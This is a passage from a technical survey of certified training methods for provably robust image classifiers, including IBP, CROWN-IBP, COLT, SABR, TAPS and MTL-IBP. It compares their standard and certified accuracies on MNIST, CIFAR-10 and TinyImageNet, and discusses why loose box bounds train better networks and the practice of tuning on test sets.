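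The two DiffAI-trained residual networks in the GPUPoly experiments were very quick to verify, but they correctly classified fewer than 40 percent of unperturbed CIFAR-10 images.

### IBP training

Gowal and colleagues, mostly at DeepMind, got considerably better results with the simplest of these domains, DiffAI's box domain. Their method, IBP training, uses a different loss, tighter bounds in the last step and a gradual training schedule.

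The loss is cross-entropy computed on worst-case scores, with the correct class's score set to its lower bound and every other score set to its upper bound. This worked better than penalising each rival class separately.

The tighter last step merges the final affine layer with the subtraction that computes each lead. In the example, this simplifies the lead to x9 + 1, so the box bound rises from −1 to 1 and the loss falls from 1.31 to 0.31. Gowal and colleagues found that this helps real networks slightly but consistently.

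The schedule is needed because box bounds on an untrained network are so loose that training on them at the full radius is unstable. The total loss is

κ · (ordinary loss) + (1 − κ) · (loss on the bounds)

Training starts with κ = 1 and ε = 0, where the bounds are exact and the method is ordinary training. It then slowly raises ε to its final value and lowers κ, typically to ½. The final ε may be larger than the radius used in testing. On MNIST with a test radius of 0.3, the best network was trained with ε = 0.4.

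IBP needs only about two extra passes through the network. On the small MNIST network, an epoch took 3.5 seconds with IBP and 8.5 seconds with PGD training using seven attack steps.

The table gives the percentages for the networks that Gowal and colleagues trained themselves. They measured certified accuracy with a mixed-integer solver, falling back on a linear program when the solver ran out of time. A dash means they obtained no useful bound.

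| Dataset and radius | Training | Standard accuracy | Empirical accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | PGD | 99.3 | 96.3 | – |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Wong and Kolter | 86.5 | 73.8 | 73.1 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | IBP | 98.3 | 93.9 | 92.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | PGD | 84.5 | 58.0 | – |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wong and Kolter | 64.0 | 54.9 | 50.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 70.2 | 54.9 | 50.0 |
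| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | PGD | 79.7 | 24.1 | – |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wong and Kolter | 29.0 | 21.9 | 20.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 49.5 | 34.8 | 32.0 |

IBP's advantage is largest at the larger radii. At 2/255 it only ties on certified accuracy with Wong and Kolter's method, whose best published result was higher, at 53.9 percent. The last group of rows makes PGD training look worse than it is. Under a 20-step attack at 8/255, PGD training had reached 47 percent empirical accuracy with a larger network, compared with 40 percent for the largest IBP network.

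Gowal and colleagues also trained a network with 1.8 million hidden units on ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. Its standard accuracy was 16 percent, and its certified accuracy at radius 1/255 was 6.1 percent. Always giving the same answer would score 0.1 percent, since there are 1,000 classes, so the proofs aren't vacuous, but a network this inaccurate has little practical use.

Training fits the network to the bounds used in the loss. For the MNIST network at radius 0.3, box analysis alone proves 91.8 percent, and the solver proves 92.0 percent. In *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) found that other bounds can do much worse on such networks. On one of their IBP-trained MNIST networks, box analysis proved 89 percent of the test images robust at the same radius, while CROWN, which is usually much tighter,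 proved 35 percent.

### CROWN-IBP

Zhang and colleagues wanted tighter bounds early in training, when box bounds are loosest and often make training diverge. Full CROWN was too slow because it starts a new back-substitution at every layer. Their method, CROWN-IBP, takes the bounds on all hidden neurons from box analysis and uses back-substitution only once, from the differences between the correct class's score and the others back to the inputs. The extra work grows with the number of classes, which is only ten for MNIST and CIFAR-10.

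This gives two lower bounds on each lead, one from box analysis and one from back-substitution. CROWN-IBP trains on a weighted average:

(1 − β) · (box bound) + β · (back-substitution bound)

An average of two valid lower bounds can't exceed the larger of them, so it is valid too. As ε grows, training can shift the weight from the back-substitution bound to the box bound (IBP). This gives tight bounds at the start and ends with IBP, which had worked better at large radii.

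On MNIST, CROWN-IBP raised certified accuracy from 91.5 to 93.0 percent at radius 0.3 and from 85.0 to 87.9 percent at 0.4. On CIFAR-10, it reached 33.1 percent at 8/255. At 2/255, Zhang and colleagues report an increase from 44.1 to 54.0 percent, but the 44.1 percent includes only what box analysis could prove about the IBP network. Gowal and colleagues had already used a solver to prove 50.0 percent for the same network, so better training accounts for about four of the ten points.

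### Shorter schedules

The gradual increase in ε made certified training slow, even though each step took little compute. One version of CROWN-IBP trained for 2,000 epochs on CIFAR-10, and ε was still rising for 900 of them. In *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021) traced the need for such long schedules to two problems.

The first is that box bounds explode in an untrained network. If each neuron has n inputs and the weights are random and symmetric around zero, an affine layer multiplies the average width of the intervals by n times the average absolute weight, and the ReLUs then halve it. Each layer therefore changes the width by a factor of

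(n/2) · (average |w|)

Xavier initialisation, a common way to choose the starting weights, makes this factor √n/4. For one fully connected layer with 32,768 inputs, the intervals become 45 times wider. Shi and colleagues instead draw the weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation √(2π)/n. The average absolute weight is then 2/n and the factor is 1.

Training also switches off too many ReLUs. A ReLU that outputs 0 on the whole ball has an interval of width zero, so switching it off is an easy way to tighten the bounds. But such a ReLU passes on no information about the image and no gradient, and a network with many of them can't classify well. Shi and colleagues add batch normalisation after every affine layer, which shifts and rescales each neuron's values to a stable average and spread. This moves the centres of the intervals towards zero, so fewer intervals are entirely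 negative. They also penalise growing intervals and an imbalance between active and inactive ReLUs while ε is rising.

With these changes, IBP training reached 35.0 percent certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in 160 epochs, and 17.6 percent on TinyImageNet at 1/255 in 80 epochs. Shi and colleagues report that total training time fell by a factor of 20 to 60. The main improvement is in speed, since certified accuracy at 8/255 is only about two percentage points higher than CROWN-IBP's original result. According to Kaulen and colleagues, all the leading methods still use Shi and colleagues' penalty terms.

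### COLT

The ETH group took a different approach in *Adversarial Training and Provable Defenses* (Balunovic and Vechev, 2020), which introduced COLT, short for convex layerwise adversarial training. COLT attacks images during training, and it also searches the verifier's enclosures for points that make a proof fail, including points that no real input can produce.

COLT trains the network in stages:

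1. It begins with PGD training on the whole network, attacking the input images as usual.
2. It freezes the first layer and encloses the values that this layer can output in a zonotope.
3. It searches the zonotope for the point on which the remaining layers do worst, and trains those layers to classify it correctly.
4. It freezes the next layer, carries the zonotope through it and repeats the search from there.

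In the example, suppose COLT has frozen the first affine layer and its ReLUs. DeepZ's zonotope for x5 and x6 contains the point (2, 1), which gives x7 = 3. No input to the network produces this point, so an attack on the inputs could never find it, but it is one of the points that make DeepZ's bound loose. COLT would train the later layers to give the right answer at this point too.

The search is no harder than ordinary PGD. Every point of a zonotope comes from setting the noise symbols to values between −1 and 1, so the attack can adjust the symbols and clip any that leave that range. Like any attack, it may miss the worst point, so COLT's loss is not a guaranteed upper bound on the worst-case loss, and a separate verifier has to produce the proofs after training.

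On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the published version of the paper reports 78.4 percent standard accuracy and 60.5 percent certified accuracy. The lab's project page still lists earlier figures of 78.8 and 58.1 percent. The best competing result at the time was 71.5 percent standard and 54.0 percent certified, which matches CROWN-IBP's figure. Some of COLT's lead in certified accuracy may be due to its verifier, which uses the commercial solver Gurobi, while Zhang and colleagues used fast bounds. The verifier can't explain the seven-point lead in standard accuracy, which doesn't depend on it.

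COLT was hard to extend to larger networks because training and proofs both take so much computation. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so its zonotope starts with 3,072 noise symbols. Carrying them all exactly through a layer takes about as much computation as 3,072 ordinary passes through it, compared with two extra passes for IBP. The training stages also have to run one after another, and a deeper network needs more of them. Certifying the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images can take several days, according to Balunovic and Vechev's instructions for running the code.

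## Why do loose bounds train better networks than tight ones?

Training with the box, the loosest relaxation in common use, usually gives better results than training with zonotopes or DeepPoly. This is surprising because tighter bounds let a verifier prove more, so training on them should produce networks that are easier to prove robust. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues demonstrated the effect in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021), using a small convolutional MNIST network. They measured each relaxation's tightness on a single, ordinarily trained copy of the network, as the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius. Then they trained a new network with each relaxation at radius 0.3 and certified it with the same relaxation.

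| Relaxation | Tightness | Certified accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Box (IBP) | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| Hybrid box | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP bounds | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| DeepPoly/CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

The hybrid box is DiffAI's hybrid using the box rule for unstable ReLUs. The third row uses CROWN-IBP's back-substitution bound throughout training, without the usual shift to box bounds.

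The hybrid box is never looser than the box, so it proves everything the box proves on any network. The best network for the box would therefore score at least as well under the hybrid. Training with the hybrid still ended three points lower, so gradient descent must have found worse weights.

### Jumps in the loss

Jovanović and colleagues attribute this to two properties of the training loss, continuity and sensitivity. A loss is continuous if it never jumps when the weights change by a tiny amount. DeepPoly's loss can jump even with a single neuron. Take y = max(0, x + w) + 1, where x lies in [−1, 1] and w is the only weight. The ReLU's input lies in [w − 1, w + 1], so DeepPoly uses the lower line with slope 0 when w ≤ 0 and slope 1 when w > 0. Its lower bound on y is then:

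- 1, if w ≤ 0
- w, if 0 < w ≤ 1

As w rises past 0, the bound drops from 1 to almost 0. The true minimum and the box bound are both 1 on either side of 0.

*Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (Balauca, Müller et al., 2024) uses the same neuron to show how a jump can leave gradient descent stuck. Suppose training minimizes this bound, starting from w = 0.5. Gradient descent moves w towards 0, where the bound is close to 0. If a step goes too far, w lands on the flat part, where the bound is 1 and the gradient is 0, so training can't lower the bound again.

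The example network from the earlier sections lies exactly at such a jump. Adding a tiny positive bias to x3 and x4 makes DeepPoly switch to the lower lines that CROWN uses. DeepPoly's upper bound on x11 then rises from 5.5 to about 6, although the true maximum barely changes.

The hybrid box's bounds jump when a ReLU becomes stable, because the method then switches from the box rule to an exact one. Jovanović and colleagues prove that the bounds from the box and DeepZ don't jump. DeepZ's slope, u/(u − l), moves gradually to 1 or 0 as a ReLU approaches stability, so the relaxation gradually becomes the exact rule.

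### Sensitivity

DeepZ still does badly in training, and Jovanović and colleagues use sensitivity to explain why. To define it, they shift all the first-layer weights by an amount δ along the gradient and write the output bounds as functions of δ. These functions are polynomials or ratios of polynomials, and the sensitivity is their highest possible degree.

For the box, the sensitivity is 1, so the bounds consist of straight pieces. In DeepZ, every unstable ReLU introduces the fraction u/(u − l), and both u and l depend on δ. The next affine layer adds many such fractions with different denominators, which multiplies the degree. With three affine layers of M neurons each and ReLUs in between, the degree can reach 6M², or 60,000 for M = 100. CROWN has the same upper limit on the degree. A high-degree function can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck, but 6M² is only an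 upper limit on the degree, not a count of the optima in a real network.

### Do these properties explain the paradox?

Jovanović and colleagues repeated the comparison on six combinations of dataset and network, all at large radii such as 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The box gave the highest certified accuracy on five, and CROWN-IBP bounds led by 0.7 points on the sixth. The box is the only one of the five relaxations that is both continuous and insensitive. However, these two properties don't predict how the other four rank. CROWN-IBP bounds are discontinuous and highly sensitive, yet they beat DeepZ, which is sensitive but continuous, in all six cases.

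A more direct test was to loosen the box bounds deliberately. In one version, the researchers widened every interval by a fixed amount ω at each end before each ReLU. In another, the widening varied between 0 and ω and jumped repeatedly as the interval's ends moved. The version with jumps is tighter, so it should train better networks if only tightness matters.

| Widening ω | No jumps | 1 jump per unit | 300 jumps per unit | 1,000 jumps per unit |
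|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 85.4% | 85.8% | 86.2% | 86.1% |
| 1 | 80.0% | 81.8% | 79.0% | 57.0% |
| 2 | 73.4% | 78.3% | 24.9% | 11.3% |

A certified accuracy of 11.3 percent means training failed completely. So large, frequent jumps can ruin training even when the bounds are tighter, while small ones do no visible harm. This is good evidence that discontinuity matters, but the relaxations are artificial, and the experiment doesn't measure how much of DeepPoly's deficit comes from its own jumps.

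Removing the jumps from existing relaxations proved difficult. If DeepPoly always uses the lower line y ≥ x for unstable ReLUs, it no longer switches between lines, but a new jump appears where a ReLU turns off. Removing that jump as well makes the bounds much looser. None of the modified relaxations outperformed the box relaxation.

### Smoothing the loss

Balauca and colleagues, from the INSAIT institute in Sofia and ETH, left the relaxations alone and smoothed the loss instead. If the shape of the loss is the problem, tight bounds should then do better. Gaussian Loss Smoothing replaces the loss at weights θ with an average over nearby weights:

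smoothed loss(θ) = average of loss(θ + e)

Each entry of e comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The researchers prove that the smoothed loss has no jumps and is differentiable everywhere, provided the original loss doesn't grow too fast. Smoothing also makes local dips shallower. On one small network, σ = 0.00005 removed a bad minimum from DeepPoly's loss, but a value ten times larger smoothed too much and flattened the loss almost completely.

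Computing the average exactly is infeasible, so they tried two approximations:

- PGPE (policy gradients with parameter-based exploration) compares the loss at θ + e and θ − e for many random e, and moves the weights towards the better side. It needs no gradients of the bounds.
- RGS (randomized gradient smoothing) averages the ordinary gradients at a few nearby points. Two points are enough in practice, so it only doubles the computation. But a gradient on either side of a jump contains no information about the jump, so RGS may not follow the smoothed loss.

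The next table gives certified accuracy for a three-layer network with 5,000 to 7,000 parameters. The researchers verified every network with MN-BaB, whichever relaxation they had used in training.

| Dataset and radius | Box, ordinary training | DeepPoly, ordinary training | Box, PGPE | DeepPoly, PGPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.2% | 90.0% | 87.0% | 91.5% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.2% | 66.7% | 74.0% | 74.3% |
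| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.7% | 36.7% | 34.1% | 39.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.7% | 23.0% | 21.8% | 22.2% |

When both use PGPE, DeepPoly beats the box in every row, as the explanation predicts, but partly because PGPE makes box training three to four points worse. DeepPoly with PGPE beats ordinary box training only at the two smaller radii, by 0.3 and 1.3 points. The effect was much larger on an MNIST network with 1,100 parameters, where PGPE raised DeepPoly's certified accuracy from 68 to 85 percent. Ordinary box training reached 82 percent on that network.

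PGPE is far too slow for larger networks. One run on the three-layer MNIST network, with 256 samples per step, took 304 GPU-hours. For larger networks, the researchers used RGS, and they also compared it with MTL-IBP, which combines losses from attacks and box bounds. These are the certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 at 2/255:

| Parameters | Box | DeepPoly | DeepPoly, RGS | MTL-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
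| 281,000 | 45.4% | 53.2% | 54.9% | 53.8% |
| 1.25 million | – | – | 59.3% | 56.4% |
| 17.2 million | 56.0% | – | – | 63.2% |

In the first row, DeepPoly beats the box by almost eight points without smoothing, and smoothing adds less than two, so the paradox does not always hold. It may depend on the radius. It may also depend on the verifier, since Jovanović and colleagues certified each network with the relaxation used to train it.

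DeepPoly with RGS is the best method in the table when the networks are the same size. Box-based methods still do better overall because they can train the largest network, which takes too much computation with DeepPoly's bounds.

### How box training makes boxes tight

The tightness figures at the start of this section come from an ordinarily trained network. Training on box bounds changes the network, and the bounds become much tighter. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, by Yuhao Mao and three colleagues at ETH, measures this with propagation tightness:

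τ = (width of the exact output range) / (width of the IBP interval)

In the example network, x11 has the exact range [1, 5] and the box range [1, 7], so τ = 4/6, or 0.67. If τ is 1, the box range is exact.

The theory covers networks without ReLUs. An input can reach an output by several paths, and each path contributes the product of its weights. For two layers, the intervals are exact only if all nonzero contributions from any given input to any given output have the same sign. The example without its ReLUs does not meet this condition, because x2 contributes 1 to x7 through x3 and −1 through x4.

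This condition severely restricts what a network can compute. If no weight is zero, the signs in one row and one column of the overall matrix determine all the others. With 100 inputs and 100 outputs, one can choose only 199 of the 10,000 signs freely. In his lecture *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2024), Mao gives the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (−3, 4) as an example that violates the condition.

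Randomly initialised networks have a τ far below 1. With one hidden layer of d neurons, τ is about √(π/(2d)), which is 0.056 for d = 500. It falls exponentially with depth, to at most about 0.0002 for six layers of that width. Shi and colleagues rescale the weights to keep the intervals from exploding, but this doesn't change τ because it scales the exact and IBP widths by the same factor.

The researchers also prove that, under certain conditions, the extra loss from a positive radius never pushes τ down. One condition is that τ is the same for every input-output pair, which need not be true of real networks. The theorem also doesn't cover ReLU networks. The researchers formalised all their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step.

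The evidence for those comes from measurements on balls so small that no ReLU changes state. The table shows results for a four-layer CIFAR-10 network. SABR, a later ETH method, runs box analysis on only a small part of the ball.

| Training and radius | τ | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 2/255 | 0.001 | 81.2% | – |
| COLT, 2/255 | 0.009 | 78.4% | 60.7% |
| SABR, 2/255 | 0.182 | 75.6% | 57.7% |
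| IBP, 2/255 | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% |
| PGD, 8/255 | 0.007 | 69.3% | – |
| COLT, 8/255 | 0.057 | 51.7% | 26.7% |
| SABR, 8/255 | 0.950 | 48.2% | 31.2% |
| IBP, 8/255 | 0.977 | 42.2% | 31.0% |

IBP training makes the intervals nearly exact at 8/255, which helps explain why box analysis alone can prove almost as much as a solver on such networks. Standard accuracy, however, falls as τ rises at both radii. At 2/255, IBP also has the lowest certified accuracy of the three certified methods, so its bounds are tighter than they need to be. The table alone doesn't show that tightness causes the lower accuracy, because the methods differ in other ways and the COLT accuracies come from earlier publications. But when the researchers varied only the size of SABR's box at 2/255, shrinking it lowered τ and raised both standard and certified accuracy, until τ fell below about 0.5.

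### Why width helps more than depth

Because τ falls much faster with depth than with width, training has to do more to make a deep network's intervals tight. The researchers trained CIFAR-10 networks of 3 to 13 layers with IBP at 2/255. The share of training images that box analysis could certify peaked at seven layers and then fell, while τ rose again beyond seven. Widening a seven-layer network kept improving the result, though by less and less.

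The gains on test images are small. Doubling the width raised IBP's certified accuracy from 55.9 to 56.2 percent at 2/255 and SABR's from 62.8 to 63.3. The paper states that extra width helped in every setting, but its figures show IBP falling from 34.2 to 34.0 percent at 8/255.

### Large radii

Tight bounds do worse than loose ones at large radii, even with smoothing. On a five-layer CIFAR-10 network at a radius of 8/255, Balauca and colleagues obtained 25.3 percent certified accuracy with DeepPoly and RGS, compared with 29.1 percent for IBP. Starting from the IBP-trained weights raised DeepPoly's accuracy to 29.3 percent, just below MTL-IBP's 29.6 percent.

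Balauca and colleagues suspect that a large radius makes many more ReLUs unstable, so the number of cases in branch and bound grows exponentially unless training restricts the network heavily. Training with DeepPoly may not restrict it enough. This is still a conjecture, and the restriction may be needed only to prove robustness, not to achieve it. They also say it is unknown whether the shape of the loss fully explains the paradox.

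According to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), IBP remains the usual choice for training, while branch-and-bound verifiers use tighter relaxations.

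## What did combining attacks with bounds achieve?

PGD training leaves networks hard to verify and IBP training leaves them inaccurate, so from 2022 researchers looked for training losses between the two. COLT had already combined attacks with bounds, but the newer methods use only box bounds and train all the layers together.

### SABR: a small box around an attack

Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*, introduced SABR, short for small adversarial bounding regions. It processes each training image in three steps:

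1. Run PGD to find a point in the ball where the loss is high.
2. Pick a ratio τ between 0 and 1, and move the point inwards until a box of radius τε around it fits inside the ball.
3. Push this small box through the network by interval arithmetic and compute the IBP loss from the result.

Here τ is a ratio of radii and is unrelated to propagation tightness. If τ is 0, the box is a single point and SABR is the same as PGD training. If τ is 1, the only box that fits is the whole ball, so SABR becomes IBP training.

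Suppose the example network is trained to keep x11 low. The worst input is then (1, 1), where x11 is 5. If PGD finds this point and τ is 0.1, both inputs range from 0.8 to 1 in the small box. Interval arithmetic then gives an upper bound of 5.2 on x11, compared with 7 for the whole square.

But PGD can also get stuck. Around (0.5, −0.2), x11 equals 2·x1 + 1, so an attack starting there raises x1 and leaves x2 unchanged. It stops at (1, −0.2), where the output is 3. SABR's bound is then 3.2, far below the true maximum, so the loss is no longer a sound bound on the worst case.

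The final proofs are still sound because, as with COLT, a separate verifier produces them by analysing the trained network on the full ball.

SABR needs a strong verifier, though. On networks trained with τ = 1, Müller and colleagues found little difference between box analysis, DeepPoly and MN-BaB. As they reduced τ, the share of inputs that box analysis could prove robust fell quickly. The share that MN-BaB could prove robust rose at first, because the networks were becoming more accurate, and fell only when τ became very small.

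The relatively small number of unstable ReLUs in SABR networks helps explain why branch and bound still works on them. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, box analysis classed 3.7 percent of the ReLUs in a SABR network as unstable, compared with 1.2 percent in an IBP network and 65.5 percent in a PGD-trained one.

### TAPS: boxes first, attacks later

Box bounds get looser with every layer, even if the first box is small. In *Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training*, Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) therefore used boxes only for the first part of the network. Their method, TAPS, encloses that part's outputs in a box and then runs PGD inside the box to find the point where the remaining layers perform worst.

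If we split the example network after its first ReLUs, the box lets x5 and x6 each range over [0, 2]. The highest output an attack can find in this box is 5, which happens to be the true maximum. Continuing with boxes would give 7, because box analysis lets x9 and x10 reach their maxima together. In general, the box makes the estimate too high and the attack makes it too low, and TAPS relies on these errors partly cancelling.

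To train the layers on both sides of the attack together, which COLT can't do, TAPS has to know how the attacked point would move if the box changed, and PGD has no well-defined derivative for this. Mao and colleagues supply an artificial one, which they call a gradient connector. For a coordinate z of the attacked point in the interval [l, u], the derivative with respect to l is

max(0, 1 − 2(z − l) / (u − l))

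A point at the lower end moves by the same amount as that end. This effect shrinks to zero at the midpoint, and the upper end works the same way.

TAPS also runs a separate attack for each rival class and multiplies its loss by the ordinary IBP loss. The IBP factor was essential. On MNIST at radius 0.3, the full method reached 93.6 percent certified accuracy, compared with 93.2 percent for IBP alone. Verification took 7 seconds per image with the full method. Without the IBP factor, it took 817 seconds per image, and the verifier certified only 17.5 percent of the images it processed in two days.

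A variant called STAPS starts from SABR's small box instead of the whole ball.

### MTL-IBP: adding the two losses

De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, showed that a much simpler combination works at least as well. Their MTL-IBP loss is a weighted average:

α · (IBP loss) + (1 − α) · (loss at the attacked input)

For the example network's margin, the attack loss is 0.31 and the box loss is 1.31. Their weighted average is 0.81 when the box loss has weight α = 0.5, and 0.32 when α = 0.01. On CIFAR-10, the best values of α were around 0.5 at radius 8/255 but between 0.001 and 0.01 at 2/255, so slightly encouraging tight boxes is enough at the smaller radius.

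De Palma and colleagues call a family of losses expressive if adjusting one setting raises the loss continuously from the attack loss to the IBP loss. They prove that SABR's loss has this property, with τ as the setting, and suggest that the property matters more than the exact formula. To support this, they built two other expressive losses. CC-IBP averages the leads inside the loss, and Exp-IBP averages the logarithms of the attack and IBP losses. With careful tuning, both performed similarly to SABR.

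The SABR and TAPS papers gave a different explanation, that a more accurate estimate of the worst-case loss produces a better network. On a small MNIST network where the exact loss could be computed, SABR's average error in estimating it was a sixth of IBP's, and TAPS's was a fifth of SABR's. De Palma and colleagues tested the explanation on CIFAR-10, using branch and bound to estimate the worst-case loss. At 2/255, the networks with the best balance of standard and worst-case loss came from training losses that were clearly too high, not from the most accurate ones. At 8/255, the best training losses were below the branch-and-bound estimate. This result is harder to interpret because that estimate is an upper bound and may itself be too high.

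### The results as first published

The table lists each method's standard / certified accuracy in percent, as its developers or their successors originally reported it. The IBP figures come from Shi and colleagues.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 66.8 / 52.9 | 48.9 / 35.0 | 25.9 / 17.9 |
| CROWN-IBP | 71.5 / 54.0 | 46.3 / 33.4 | 25.6 / 17.9 |
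| COLT | 78.4 / 60.5 | 51.7 / 27.5 | – |
| SABR | 79.2 / 62.8 | 52.4 / 35.1 | 28.9 / 20.5 |
| TAPS | 75.1 / 61.6 | 49.8 / 35.1 | 28.3 / 20.8 |
| STAPS | 79.8 / 63.0 | 52.8 / 34.7 | 29.0 / 22.2 |
| MTL-IBP | 80.1 / 63.2 | 53.4 / 35.4 | 37.6 / 26.1 |

At 2/255, SABR gained about ten points over IBP in certified accuracy and twelve in standard accuracy. At 8/255, standard accuracy improved but certified accuracy hardly changed. SortNet, a network design that limits how fast its outputs can change, did better than SABR at 8/255, with 54.8 percent standard and 40.4 percent certified accuracy. It did worse than SABR on the other two benchmarks.

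Much of MTL-IBP's lead on TinyImageNet, which looks like the biggest advance after SABR, came from tuning. When De Palma and colleagues tuned SABR themselves on that dataset, it performed nearly as well as their own methods.

### CTBENCH: the same tuning for every method

In CTBENCH, Mao and colleagues at the SRI Lab and INSAIT put the main methods into one library. They systematically tuned each method, used it to train the same seven-layer network, and verified the trained networks with MN-BaB.

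They also fixed faults in the code earlier researchers had used. Batch normalisation relies on averages over the current batch of images. Some programs used one set of averages during the attack and another for the ordinary loss, so the two parts of the loss came from slightly different networks. Others split a large batch to save memory and computed the averages over each small piece rather than the whole batch.

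Most methods improved, and the older ones often improved the most. At 2/255, IBP's certified accuracy rose from 52.9 to 56.0 percent and MTL-IBP's from 63.2 to 64.4 percent, so MTL-IBP still led by more than eight points. At 8/255, MTL-IBP's lead in certified accuracy shrank from 0.5 points to 0.1, but its standard accuracy was still almost six points higher than IBP's.

The networks also tend to fail on the same images. Mao and colleagues tested six networks, each trained with a different method, on the 10,000 MNIST test images at radius 0.3. For 452 images, none of the six was provably robust. If the networks failed independently, the expected number would be 0, so some images seem to be hard for all these methods.

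The measurements also support the idea that IBP training restricts networks more than necessary. At small radii, the networks with the loosest box bounds consistently had the highest certified accuracy, but there was no clear relationship at large radii.

### Comparing whole trade-off curves

CTBENCH still compared one network per method. This can mislead because each method has settings that trade standard accuracy for certified accuracy, and researchers choose them according to which they prefer. Kaulen and colleagues therefore compared Pareto fronts. A network is on a method's Pareto front if no other network found with that method beats it on one measure without doing worse on the other.

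Kaulen and colleagues ran an automated search with 300 training runs for each method and benchmark. They estimated certified accuracy with fast bounds during the search, then verified networks from the front with α,β-CROWN, allowing 1,000 seconds per image. The table shows CTBENCH's results beside the points they chose from their fronts for comparison, as standard / certified accuracy.

| Method | Tuned by | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
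|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | CTBENCH | 67.5 / 56.0 | 48.5 / 35.3 | 26.8 / 19.8 |
| IBP | Kaulen and colleagues | 69.2 / 56.0 | 51.0 / 35.4 | 32.1 / 21.6 |
| CROWN-IBP | CTBENCH | 67.6 / 57.1 | 48.3 / 32.6 | 28.4 / 22.1 |
| CROWN-IBP | Kaulen and colleagues | 76.3 / 60.9 | 52.5 / 34.4 | 30.8 / 22.2 |
| SABR | CTBENCH | 77.9 / 63.6 | 52.7 / 35.3 | 30.6 / 21.0 |
| SABR | Kaulen and colleagues | 80.2 / 64.4 | 56.1 / 34.3 | 42.1 / 27.4 |
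| MTL-IBP | CTBENCH | 78.8 / 64.4 | 54.3 / 35.4 | 36.0 / 27.7 |
| MTL-IBP | Kaulen and colleagues | 79.9 / 64.5 | 54.2 / 35.3 | 39.8 / 30.7 |

At the two smaller radii, only SABR and MTL-IBP contribute to the combined front of all the methods. SABR is best for high standard accuracy and MTL-IBP for high certified accuracy, though the difference is small on CIFAR-10.

At 8/255, all four methods contribute to the combined front, and they differ only modestly. Kaulen and colleagues report that IBP and CROWN-IBP do best at the end of the front with higher standard accuracy, but the two IBP networks they list individually don't show this, with standard accuracies of only 51.0 and 52.6 percent. Still, IBP dates from 2018, and four years of work on combined losses have barely raised certified accuracy at this radius.

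Part of the older methods' improvement came from restoring the ordinary loss on unperturbed images, which Shi and colleagues had removed from IBP training. In the search, IBP and CROWN-IBP gave better trade-offs when this loss kept a substantial weight.

Small differences in these tables mean little. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained their networks with three random seeds, the standard deviation reached half a point, more than the 0.1 points separating IBP from MTL-IBP in certified accuracy at 8/255.

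### Tuning on the test set

Nearly all these numbers have a more serious problem. Researchers in this field commonly choose their settings based on accuracy on the test images, then report accuracy on the same images. De Palma and colleagues say they did this to make their results comparable with earlier ones, and Kaulen and colleagues did the same in their main experiments for that reason.

To measure the effect of tuning on test images, Kaulen and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 search, using a held-out fifth of the training images to choose the settings. At 2/255, every resulting front was worse than the one tuned on the test images, and at 8/255 almost every one was. They conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated how well the methods work on new images. Some of the drop may come from training on fewer images, but the published accuracies are probably optimistic. Each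 proof still holds for its image, regardless of how the settings were chosen.

Fair comparisons also take a lot of computing time. Verifying the MTL-IBP networks for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 took 1,311 hours. Cutting the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image reduced this to 208 hours and left the front unchanged, so Kaulen and colleagues argue that researchers should aim for networks that can be verified quickly.

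### Learning from an adversarially trained teacher

Two methods from 2026 use a PGD-trained network differently, as the teacher in knowledge distillation, where a new network, the student, learns to imitate it. The student and teacher have the same architecture, so the aim isn't to make the network smaller.

*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, by De Palma, introduces CC-Dist, which trains a student network to imitate a teacher's features, the values that enter the last affine layer. The method computes the teacher's features on the unperturbed image. For the student, it computes the features at an attacked input and box bounds on the features over the whole ball, then mixes the two with the same weight α as in CC-IBP to get an interval for each feature. It adds to the CC-IBP loss the squared distance from the teacher's value to the farther end of that interval.

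*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, from Queen's University Belfast, introduces AD-CERT, which doesn't use bounds to make the student imitate the teacher. It takes the MTL-IBP loss and replaces the attack part with a measure of how far the student's class probabilities on the attacked image are from the teacher's on the unperturbed one. The new term has the same effect on the weights as PGD training with the teacher's probabilities as labels. With ordinary labels, the loss always falls as the correct class's lead in score grows. If the teacher gives 70 percent to "cat" and 25 percent to "dog", the ideal lead of cat over dog is log(0.70/0.25), or about 1.03, and a larger lead increases the loss.

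The table compares each method with its closest counterpart without a teacher. The CC-IBP and CC-Dist figures are averages over six training runs.

| Method | Teacher | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-IBP | No | 79.8 / 63.5 | 54.1 / 34.9 | 41.3 / 26.5 |
| CC-Dist | Yes | 81.6 / 64.4 | 55.2 / 35.1 | 43.9 / 27.6 |
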